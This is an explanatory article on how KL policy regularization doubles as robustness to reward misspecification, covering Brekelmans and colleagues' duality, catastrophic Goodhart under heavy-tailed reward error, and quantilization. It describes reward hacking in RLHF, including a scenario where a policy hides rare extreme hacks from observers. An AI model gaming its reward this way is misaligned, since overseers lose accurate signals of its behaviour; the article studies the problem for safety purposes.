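# Rob Brekelmans's policy-regularization duality and robustness to reward misspecification

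## What did Brekelmans and his co-authors prove?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a language model, this is the probability of each response to a prompt. Policy regularization subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from a chosen reference policy, π0. Engineers use such penalties for several reasons, commonly including stable training and robustness. In 2022, Brekelmans and six co-authors made the connection to robustness exact by showing that maximizing the penalized reward is mathematically the same problem as preparing for an opponent who can alter the reward within limits.

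This matters in practice because rewards are often partly wrong. Designers can seldom write down what they want as a formula, so they train on a proxy reward, r, instead of the true reward, r', which they want maximized. When language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is itself a model, fitted to people's preferences between responses. Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy and true rewards that changes which behaviour is best. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true reward. A common precaution is to keep the trained policy near one whose behaviour the designers already know. In RLHF that is usually the base model, the model before reinforcement learning.

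The result comes from *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), which Rob Brekelmans wrote with Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya, Grégoire Delétang, Markus Kunesch, Shane Legg and Pedro Ortega. Brekelmans was then at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and his co-authors were at DeepMind. In the introduction, they suggest that an agent can turn uncertainty about its reward into regularization of its policy. They say this is especially relevant to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and to learning from human preferences.

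### From a penalty to an opponent

Take a single decision with a finite list of actions. The usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average, under the new policy, of the log of the ratio of new to reference probability:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π0(a)]

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves weight onto actions that π0 rarely takes. The regularized objective is the expected proxy reward minus the penalty:

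J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

The number β is the inverse strength of the penalty, so a small β means a strong penalty. (Some of the RLHF literature uses β for the coefficient itself, which reverses the meaning.)

The derivation rests on convex duality. A smooth convex function, one that curves upward everywhere, can be rebuilt from its tangents: at each point the function equals the height of the highest tangent. The convex conjugate is the function that records, for each slope, where the tangent sits. The KL penalty is convex in π, so it has such a description. The "slope" here is a list of numbers Δr(a), one for each action:

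(1/β) KL(π‖π0) = max over Δr of { Σ π(a) Δr(a) − (1/β) [Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)) − 1] }

We can check this by setting the derivative with respect to each Δr(a) to zero, which gives π(a) = π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)), or Δr(a) = (1/β) log [π(a)/π0(a)]. The square bracket is then zero because the probabilities π(a) sum to one, leaving the KL penalty.

Now substitute this expression into J(π). The penalty enters with a minus sign, so the maximum becomes a minimum, and the designer's problem reads:

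max over π, min over Δr of { Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δr(a)] + (1/β) [Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)) − 1] }

This is a game between an agent and an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, then the adversary subtracts Δr(a) from the reward of each action a and incurs a penalty. Δr is the reward error, proxy minus true reward, so a positive value means that the proxy overrates the action. The penalty rises exponentially with the size of the cut and in proportion to how often the reference policy takes the action. The same cut therefore incurs a much smaller penalty on an action the reference policy almost never takes than on one it takes all the time.

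Brekelmans and colleagues prove that a fixed budget can replace this price without changing the value of the game. For the KL penalty the budget is:

Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 1

The robust set consists of the modified rewards r' = r − Δr that satisfy this inequality. The inequality contains π0 and β but not π, so under a KL penalty the set of errors is the same for every policy.

The guarantee is then as follows. For any policy π, and for every modified reward r' in the robust set,

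Σ π(a) r'(a) ≥ Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

If the true reward is in the robust set, the policy's expected true reward is at least the value of its regularized objective, computed with the proxy. This follows almost directly from the maximum formula above, which implies that the penalty is at least Σ π(a) Δr(a) minus the bracketed term for any Δr. Inside the robust set the bracketed term is zero or negative, so the penalty is at least Σ π(a) Δr(a), the average amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true reward under π. The guarantee does not make π the best policy for r', and it does not cover rewards outside the set.

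### The worst case, and a policy with no favourite

Against a given policy, the most damaging error within the budget is the one that solved the maximization:

Δr(a) = (1/β) log [π(a)/π0(a)]

The adversary lowers the reward for actions that training has made more likely than they were under π0, and raises it for actions that training has made less likely. Given any trained policy, its reference π0 and β, one can therefore calculate the particular reward error the policy is hedged against.

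The worst-case formula simplifies further for the best regularized policy, π*(a) = π0(a) exp(β [r(a) − V]), which has the form of a Bayesian update of π0. Here V = (1/β) log Σ π0(a) exp(β r(a)) is the maximum value of the regularized objective, and it lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest reward available. Substituting π* into the formula gives Δr(a) = r(a) − V, because the logarithm undoes the exponential. In reinforcement learning this quantity is called the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of the situation. Subtracting it from the proxy reward leaves every action with the same modified reward, V.

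So at the optimum the agent is indifferent between its actions. This is a known property of Nash equilibria. Each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so a player who randomizes must be indifferent between the options they mix. This indifference also explains why the regularized policy randomizes.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the robust set with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the formulas give the first action probability 0.574 and the second 0.426. The worst-case errors are log(0.574/0.5) = +0.139 and log(0.426/0.5) = −0.161. The modified rewards are 1.1 − 0.139 and 0.8 + 0.161, which both equal 0.961. These errors reach the robust set's limit of 1, since 0.5 × e^0.139 + 0.5 × e^−0.161 = 0.574 + 0.426 = 1.

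Other policies have lower floors than the regularized one. A policy that always takes the first action earns 1.1 if the proxy is right, but its KL divergence from the uniform policy is log 2, or 0.693, so its floor is only 0.407. The adversary can push it almost that low by cutting the first action's reward by nearly 0.693 and offsetting this with a huge increase on the second, which the policy never takes. The uniform policy has a floor of 0.95, the same as its average proxy reward. The regularized policy averages 0.972 under the proxy and has the highest floor, 0.961. It does better than its floor when the errors are less harmful. For example, if both actions were really worth 1.0, the errors would be +0.1 and −0.2, the budget sum would be 0.962, and the policy would score 1.0.

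Changing the strength of the penalty in the same example gives the following.

| β | Probability of first action | Worst-case error, first action | Worst-case error, second action | Guaranteed floor | Upper limit on overrating of either action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strong penalty) | 0.507 | +0.149 | −0.151 | 0.951 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.574 | +0.139 | −0.161 | 0.961 | 0.693 |
| 10 (weak penalty) | 0.953 | +0.064 | −0.236 | 1.036 | 0.069 |

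A stronger penalty enlarges the robust set, whose limit is (log 2)/β (last column), but it also lowers the floor. The worst-case errors hardly change between β = 1 and β = 0.1, even though the limit is ten times larger, because at β = 0.1 the policy is almost uniform. If the adversary lowers the reward for one action, it must raise the reward for the other by roughly the same amount, and the policy chooses that other action nearly as often.

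### Many steps, and other penalties

Most reinforcement learning involves a sequence of decisions, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. The argument still holds if the budget applies separately in each state. The guarantee is then that, along the policy's own path, the expected discounted sum of true rewards is at least the expected discounted sum of proxy rewards minus penalties. In the formulas for the optimum, the immediate reward is replaced by Q(a, s), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The worst-case error becomes Q(a, s) − V(s), the usual multi-step advantage. Indifference holds in each state and coincides with a condition called path consistency, which earlier researchers had used as a training objective and which can also certify that a policy is optimal.

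Brekelmans and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the wider family of α-divergences, which are measures of distance between distributions indexed by a number α. KL(π‖π0) is the case α = 1, and the reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π), is the case α = 0. A power function replaces the exponential in the budget, and the budget becomes the requirement that the penalty's convex conjugate be at most zero. With an α-divergence, the best policy can give an action zero probability, and the agent is then no longer indifferent between the actions under the modified rewards. In the two-action example with α = 2 and β = 10, the best policy always takes the first action. The modified rewards are 1.05 and 0.95, so the agent clearly prefers the first action. The match with the advantage then holds only with a correction term for the action that is never taken.

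### The grid world

The paper's sequential experiment uses a small grid world. The agent receives +5 for reaching a reward pill and −1 for stepping in water, with a discount factor of 0.99. The authors trained policies at three penalty strengths, with a uniform reference policy, using tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state-action pair. They then coloured each move by its worst-case error.

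In the square left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right to the goal and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A strong penalty makes the agent hedge against large changes of this kind and lowers its regularized objective. When the penalty is weak, the adversary is weak too, and the agent's behaviour is nearly deterministic. The authors confirmed that the policies were optimal for their objectives by checking that the modified values were equal across actions in each state.

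The experiment illustrates the theory. It doesn't test a language model or a learned reward, and the colours come from the formula, so it gives no evidence about which reward errors occur in practice.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had gone further and scored trained policies on altered rewards. On four simulated control tasks, they compared ordinary reinforcement learning with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. Both kinds of policy did well on the original reward, but only the maximum-entropy policies did well on the worst-case one. That worst-case reward came from their own theorem, so the test confirms that the algorithm behaves as the theorem predicts but provides little evidence about how the policies would handle the mistakes in a learned reward.

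### What was new

Ortega and Lee (2014) had already developed much of the central idea in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Pedro Ortega is also an author of the 2022 paper. The earlier paper models agents with limited resources for planning and derives the single-decision game with a KL penalty. Its adversary faces the same kind of exponential penalty, and the adversary's optimal choices equal the worst-case errors above up to a constant. Ortega and Lee also proved the indifference result, but they did not describe a set of rewards for which a guarantee holds.

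Other parts came from papers published in 2021. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka's *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* proved a duality for general convex regularizers over many steps, and expressed the adversary's changes to the reward through the value function. Eysenbach and Levine gave an explicit robust set for the entropy bonus.

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), Derman, Geist and Mannor worked in the opposite direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and deriving the regularizer it implies. For the KL penalty, their set separately limits how much each action can be overrated, to log [π(a)/π0(a)] when β = 1. Brekelmans and his co-authors' 2022 set includes theirs and is larger, because it allows a larger error on one action in exchange for a smaller one elsewhere. Both sets have the same worst case.

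Brekelmans and colleagues derived the robust set for KL and α-divergence penalties over many steps. They also wrote the worst-case error in two forms, one using the policy and the other using the value function, and showed that both equal the advantage at the optimum.

Brekelmans and his co-authors also corrected a conclusion by Eysenbach and Levine that would have been a problem for anyone relying on regularization for safety. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. They recommend a larger entropy bonus to make a policy robust to a larger set of changes in the environment's dynamics, but an appendix to their paper argues that a larger bonus can make a policy less robust to changes in the reward.

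The trouble comes from a missing reference policy. Their budget is Σ exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 1. With two actions and no error, the left side is already 2, so the proxy itself falls outside the set. Every term is positive, so every Δr(a) must be negative to meet the budget, and the policy is robust only to rewards higher than the one it trained on. Strengthening the bonus, which lowers β, makes this worse. If both actions' rewards change equally, each must rise by at least (log 2)/β to fit the budget, which is 0.069 at β = 10 and 6.93 at β = 0.1.

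Putting the uniform reference policy back into the sum removes the problem. The set then contains the proxy and grows with the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy does not change, because with n actions the entropy-regularized objective exceeds the KL-regularized one by a constant, (log n)/β. The entropy version's guaranteed minimum for that policy is higher by the same constant, but it holds for fewer rewards.

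## Which reward errors does the guarantee cover?

The guarantee covers reward errors that satisfy the budget constraint, Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a)) ≤ 1, which excludes some ordinary errors. Suppose a proxy overrates one action that the reference policy sometimes takes and rates every other action correctly. The overrated action adds more than π0(a) to the sum and the others add exactly their probabilities, so the total exceeds 1. Overrating several actions makes the total larger. An error that only overrates is therefore never in the robust set, however small the error or strong the penalty.

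### Overrating needs an offset

Brekelmans and colleagues describe a trade-off for the adversary which, for a misspecified proxy, means that overrating in one place must come with underrating elsewhere. Because the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the exponential of β times the average error under π0 is at most the average of exp(β Δr) under π0. The budget caps the latter average at 1, so the average error must be at most zero. Unless the proxy is right about everything the reference policy does, it must therefore underrate that behavior on average.

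The offset can be small when the overrated action is rare. For example, with β = 1, if the reference policy gives a response one time in a million and the proxy overrates it by 10, the guarantee still covers the error as long as the proxy underrates every other response by 0.022. But if the overrating reaches (1/β) log [1/π0(a)], which is 13.8 here, no amount of underrating elsewhere can offset it.

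This condition is odd because it depends on the reward's zero point. Training on a proxy that overrates every response by 0.3 produces the same policy as training on the correct reward, yet the proxy's error lies outside the robust set. Reward models trained on comparisons between responses determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an additive constant.

### A bound for other errors

Shifting the error by a constant gets around the problem. Let

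c = (1/β) log Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a))

and subtract c from the error on every action. The budget sum becomes exactly 1, so the shifted error is in the robust set, and the matching modified reward is r' + c. Applying the guarantee to r' + c and moving c to the other side gives

Σ π(a) r'(a) ≥ J(π) − (1/β) log Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a))

where J(π) is the value of the regularized objective. This bound is a deduction from the paper's constraint and isn't among the contributions that Brekelmans and colleagues list. Rearranged, it is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from probability theory. It holds for every policy and for every error with a finite exponential average under π0.

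The correction c measures how bad the error is. If the error is normally distributed under π0 with mean μ and variance σ², then c = μ + βσ²/2. A stronger penalty (smaller β) shrinks the variance term but doesn't change μ. Inside the robust set, c is zero or negative, so the shifted bound is at least as high as the original one.

### No guarantee of beating the reference policy

A designer usually wants to know whether training improved on the reference policy, but can't determine this from either bound. The earlier two-action example (proxy rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, β = 1, floor 0.961) shows why.

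| Error on first and second action | Budget sum | True reward of regularized policy | True reward of reference policy | Shifted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −1 | 0.74 | 1.340 | 1.400 | 1.267 |
| +0.5, 0 | 1.32 | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| +0.3, +0.3 | 1.35 | 0.672 | 0.650 | 0.661 |

With errors of +0.1 and −1, the true rewards are 1.0 and 1.8. The error is inside the robust set, and the policy earns 1.34, far above its floor. But the proxy ranks the two actions in the wrong order, and the reference policy would have earned 1.40, so training lowered the true reward even though the guarantee held. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because the floor is computed from the proxy, and errors in the robust set also raise the reference policy's true reward above its proxy score.

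Errors of +0.5 and 0 fall outside the set. The policy then earns only 0.685, which is far below the original floor but just above the shifted bound of 0.680. The reference policy again earns more, at 0.70. When the proxy overrates both actions by 0.3, the error is also outside the set, but the proxy still ranks the actions correctly and training helps.

The best regularized policy earns more true reward r' than the reference policy π0 exactly when r' and exp(βr) have positive covariance under π0, where r is the proxy reward. When the penalty is very strong, this condition reduces to a positive correlation between proxy and true reward across π0's outputs. A true reward can be in the robust set without meeting it.

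### Heavy-tailed error

The shifted bound is useless when the exponential average is infinite. Error is heavy-tailed when its large values are common enough to make this average infinite at every positive β, so no penalty is strong enough to make the correction finite. An infinite correction shows only that this proof fails, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the protection also fails when error is heavy-tailed.

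By their first theorem, any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average can be changed so that its average exceeds any target, however high, while its KL divergence from the original stays within any allowance, however small. The proof does this by raising the total probability of outcomes above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is now any fixed number, and scaling down the probability of everything else to make room. Outcomes above t are worth at least t, so the change adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log [1/P(t)], where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

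For example, let t be one million and c be 100, so that outcomes above a million now occur once in 10,000 tries. If the original chance of exceeding t was 1/t³, a heavy tail, this change raises the average by at least 100 with a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the original chance was e^(−t), a light tail, the same change has a KL divergence of nearly 100 nats.

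To extend the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues use two features of RLHF: each step only appends a token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some token-by-token policy. They also prove that if a quantity is light-tailed, its average under a policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence between the two goes to zero. It follows that when the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and no more true reward than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence limits neither the error nor the true reward, so the true reward could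 take any value.

The link to the robust set is exact. Among policies within KL divergence ε of π0, the upper limit on the average error is the lowest value, over all β > 0, of (1/β) [ε + log Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a))]. For heavy-tailed error, all these values are infinite. Kwa and colleagues don't cite Brekelmans and colleagues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to drawing the connection, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trace the failure of KL arguments to missing exponential moments and cite Kwa and colleagues, but not Brekelmans and colleagues.

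Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) present a related result in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Their adversary changes the probability distribution over a single response's reward, under a KL penalty, and the worst case is again the log of an exponential average. When the distribution has heavy tails, estimates of that average become unstable, so they recommend a different measure. Their formula adjusts the score of each response and doesn't bound a policy's true reward.

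### Would training find such a policy?

Kwa and colleagues note that the theorem's low-KL policies are only one family of policies with high proxy reward, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed KL penalty, they think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case true reward might grow too. They worry more about setups that cap the KL divergence or steer it to a target. In those setups, a policy can keep raising its proxy reward by making rare hacks more extreme, and it loses little proxy reward if its ordinary responses get worse.

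A bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce another error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, designers clip the profits in a trading agent's reward, which leaves the agent with no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

Kwa (2024) had presented the argument that May in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kwa pointed out that such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so an observer who sees only its actions could miss the problem. A reader objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn from them, and that rewards big enough to change the policy despite being so rare should then be trivial to catch as outliers. The reader allowed that a model might instead work out its reward function and go straight to an extreme response it had never tried,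 but called this a much more speculative story.

The post was corrected in response to the criticism and now says "difficult" instead of "impossible". The remaining concern was future training methods that optimize better, or that people can't inspect well enough to see the outliers. The criticism seems right for RLHF as developers now practise it, since the training code computes a score for every sampled response and can log it.

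### Light-tailed error and independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best regularized policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and that true reward has no upper limit.

If the error is independent of the true reward under π0, the best policy gets the same average true reward as it would have by training on the true reward with the same penalty. The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(βr), which equals exp(βr') times exp(βΔr). Independence means that exp(βΔr) has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels, provided that average is finite. If the true reward is normally distributed with variance σ² under π0, the policy's average true reward is βσ² higher than the reference policy's.

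Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They also show that a natural weaker assumption, that the proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward, isn't enough. In their example, true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then favors responses with true reward between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. Average true reward approaches 1, rather than the 0 they report, because responses with true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same proxy reward. Their conclusion that true reward stops growing still holds.

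They also use dependence to explain why optimizing too hard against small reward models lowered true reward in experiments that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. That could not have happened if the error had been light-tailed and independent.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They couldn't observe the error directly, so they examined the proxy reward. A light-tailed proxy reward is evidence of light-tailed error but not proof, because heavy tails in the error and in the true reward could cancel.

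They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The Llama texts are the better test because a language model is a realistic reference policy.

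Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. A policy that copies Llama 99% of the time and otherwise produces the best sequence they found would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed pattern. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out higher-scoring ones.

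Zhang and colleagues likewise report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty. As the model moved away from its reference policy, its proxy reward generally kept rising, but its score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

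They also trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. The rewards it collected under a KL penalty had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But the theorem concerns tails under the reference policy, and these rewards came from a policy already trained towards extreme rewards.

Measuring tails is harder than these results may suggest. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested standard estimates on toxicity scores for language-model outputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the tail index, a measure of heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Tails that had looked heavy also came out light once Zhou corrected for the scores' upper limit of 1. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric tail model nor checked whether their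 estimates were stable. But Zhou's examples are mostly of tails wrongly estimated as heavy, so they don't overturn a finding of light tails.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates tails for each prompt, but it uses "heavy-tailed" differently, for bounded rewards where many responses score near the maximum. Its estimates therefore don't test the condition in Kwa's theorem.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, compared proxy scores directly with true reward on tasks where a program can check the answer. They studied best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so their results are evidence about reward error but not about KL-penalized training itself. Using 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks, they found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation.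 They also prove that a sample can't be used to determine what happens at a larger N, because a heavy-tailed component can be too rare to change the observed curve and still ruin selection when more responses are drawn.

Their simulations support the worry about dependence. When normally distributed error was largest for the worst responses, selecting more strongly on the proxy could do worse than choosing at random, even without a heavy tail. In one failing case, the proxy still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time.

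## How does a KL penalty compare with quantilization and other limits?

A KL penalty can stay small even when a policy makes a very rare action thousands of times more likely. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015, instead limits how much more likely any action can become. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the reference policy, restricted to the top fraction q of its probability. With q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1% of that probability. With q = 1, it is the reference policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the reference policy can take.

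Taylor considered policies that satisfy a cost constraint:

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a), for every cost function c ≥ 0

A cost function assigns each action the harm that the proxy may have missed. The designer doesn't need to know which cost function is correct, because the constraint covers all of them. Among the policies that meet the constraint, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's workshop paper on the idea, states that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

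The proof starts with a cost function that is 1 on a single action and 0 everywhere else. The constraint then becomes π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q, and since the action was arbitrary, this cap applies to every action. Conversely, if every action obeys the cap, multiplying by c(a) and summing gives back the constraint. Under these caps, a policy gets the most proxy reward by filling the highest-ranked actions up to their caps until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

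### The quantilizer's adversary

Quantilization can also be described as a game against an adversary who alters the reward. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and its average error under π0 is at most k. The worst-case error falls entirely on the action with the highest ratio π(a)/π0(a), and the policy then loses k times that ratio. If the ratio is capped at 1/q, the policy's expected true reward is therefore at least Σ π(a) r(a) − k/q, where r is the proxy reward. For any given cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward, so the policy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer for some q.

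Written like the KL game, the problem is:

max over π, min over Δr of { Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δr(a)] + (1/q) Σ π0(a) max(Δr(a), 0) }

The adversary's penalty now rises in proportion to the overrating, whereas under KL it rises exponentially. If π(a) exceeds the cap π0(a)/q for some action, the adversary gains more from cutting that action's reward than it loses to the penalty, so it can keep cutting without limit. If no action exceeds its cap, the adversary gains nothing. The policy therefore faces a hard limit on each action's probability instead of a gradual penalty.

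Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered other assumptions about the proxy's error. If the proxy can overrate actions only by a bounded amount but underrate them without limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or copying the reference policy, never from anything in between. If the error is unbounded in both directions, only copying gives a guarantee.

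That last result depends on Carey's choice to limit the net average error, which lets a huge underrating of one action offset a huge overrating of another. If k instead limits only the average overrating, Σ π0(a) max(Δr(a), 0), the quantilizer's guarantee holds however badly the proxy underrates other actions. The KL budget doesn't have this problem, because an underrated action's term in its sum can't fall below zero.

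### A rare harmful action

Suppose the reference policy takes a harmful action one time in a million. That action has a proxy reward of 100 and a true reward of −100. Every other action has a reward of 0 on both.

| Policy | Probability of harmful action | Expected harm | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0 |
| KL-optimal, β = 1 | almost 100% | 100 | 13.8 |
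| KL-optimal, β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| KL-optimal, β = 0.046 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

A KL penalty can match the quantilizer here, but only if the designer picks β to suit the size of the reward. The weight that the KL-optimal policy gives an action grows exponentially with its proxy reward. If a bug gave the harmful action a proxy reward of 1,000 instead of 100, the policy with β = 0.046 would take it almost every time. The quantilizer's behavior would not change, because it uses only the ranking. When the designer knows the range of the proxy reward, this difference mostly disappears, because no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(β × range).

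The cap limits unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses. If the rare action were really worth 100, the quantilizer would gain 0.01 from it, while the KL-optimal policy at β = 1 would gain almost 100.

Carey (2019) argues in the forum post *When to use quantilization* that agents which maximize a weighted mix of reward and imitation can suffer unlimited losses, because they tend to settle on one action. The KL-optimal policy randomizes instead, because KL divergence includes an entropy term that a simple bonus for choosing likely actions lacks. The policy still has a weaker form of this problem, since only the size of the proxy reward limits how far it can raise an action's probability.

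### What each limit requires of the error

For KL, the upper limit on a policy's average error uses the exponential average of the error under π0, and it fails when the error is heavy-tailed. Chi-squared divergence requires less. It is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) [π(a)/π0(a) − 1]²

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the error under π0. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, subtracting the constant μ from the error changes nothing in the following difference:

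Σ π(a) Δr(a) − μ = Σ π0(a) [π(a)/π0(a) − 1] [Δr(a) − μ]

The average of a product is at most the product of the factors' root-mean-squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the right-hand side is at most σ√χ².

| What is limited | Upper limit on the policy's average error | Requirement under π0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | (1/β) [KL + log Σ π0(a) exp(β Δr(a))] | finite exponential average for some β > 0 |
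| Chi-squared divergence | μ + σ√χ² | finite variance |
| Largest probability ratio, 1/q | (1/q) Σ π0(a) max(Δr(a), 0) | finite mean |

The requirements get weaker down the table because the limits on the policy get stricter. If no ratio exceeds 1/q, then chi-squared divergence is at most 1/q − 1 and KL divergence is at most log(1/q). The reverse is not true. In the rare-action example, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 464.

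The gap can be much larger when the error has heavy tails. In the earlier example, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, here assumed for every t of at least 1. The policy that pushed the error above a million once in 10,000 tries had a tiny KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is at least ten billion. Because this error has a finite variance, a limit on chi-squared divergence also limits the average error. A ratio cap of 100 keeps the average error below 7.0, because it can't exceed the average of the worst 1% of errors under π0. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the variance is infinite and a chi-squared limit, like a KL limit, doesn't bound the average error, but the cap still keeps it to at most 20.

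A finite limit can still be large. To calculate any of these limits, a designer needs facts about the error that can't be learned from the proxy alone.

### Weaknesses of quantilization

The cap weakens quickly over repeated choices. If an agent quantilizes two independent choices separately with q = 1/8, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice limits the factor to 8. After ten separate choices at q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely.

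Taylor gave an extreme example in which a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and the reference policy chooses each with probability one half. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the result as software. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the reference policy, but the full sequence could encode a dangerous program.

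Capping whole sequences prevents this but leaves little room for improving each choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) instead assumes that the harm from each choice is independent of the other choices. This lets it extend quantilization to sequential decisions with a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption rules out cases like the trading program, where all the harm comes from the combination of choices.

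Quantilizers are also hard to build when q is small. The direct method is to draw many actions from the reference policy, score them and choose at random from the top fraction q. This works for q = 0.01 but needs millions of draws for q = 0.000001. Best-of-N selection has the same kind of cap, because the chance of choosing an action is at most the chance that it appears among the N draws, which is at most N × π0(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same cost guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer, and in the example above it takes the harmful action 0.01% of the time. But it can only choose an action that the reference policy produces in those 100 draws.

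Training a quantilizer directly is harder because the constraint covers every possible cost function, and training cannot check them all. One could train a second model to look for costs on which the policy does much worse than the reference, but the guarantee would then cover only costs that this model can learn. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

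Finally, the guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the reference policy's own harm, so it gives little protection if that policy is already dangerous. MIRI notes that results depend strongly on the reference distribution, and that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If a reference policy's large harms and large benefits roughly cancel, a quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. A KL penalty depends on its reference policy in much the same way.

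Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of two control tasks, Mountain Car and Hopper, and one video game, Video Pinball. The training data were 901 recorded episodes for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the fraction of episodes with the highest proxy reward. The proxies rewarded moving right in Mountain Car and leaning forward in Hopper. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, which players can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

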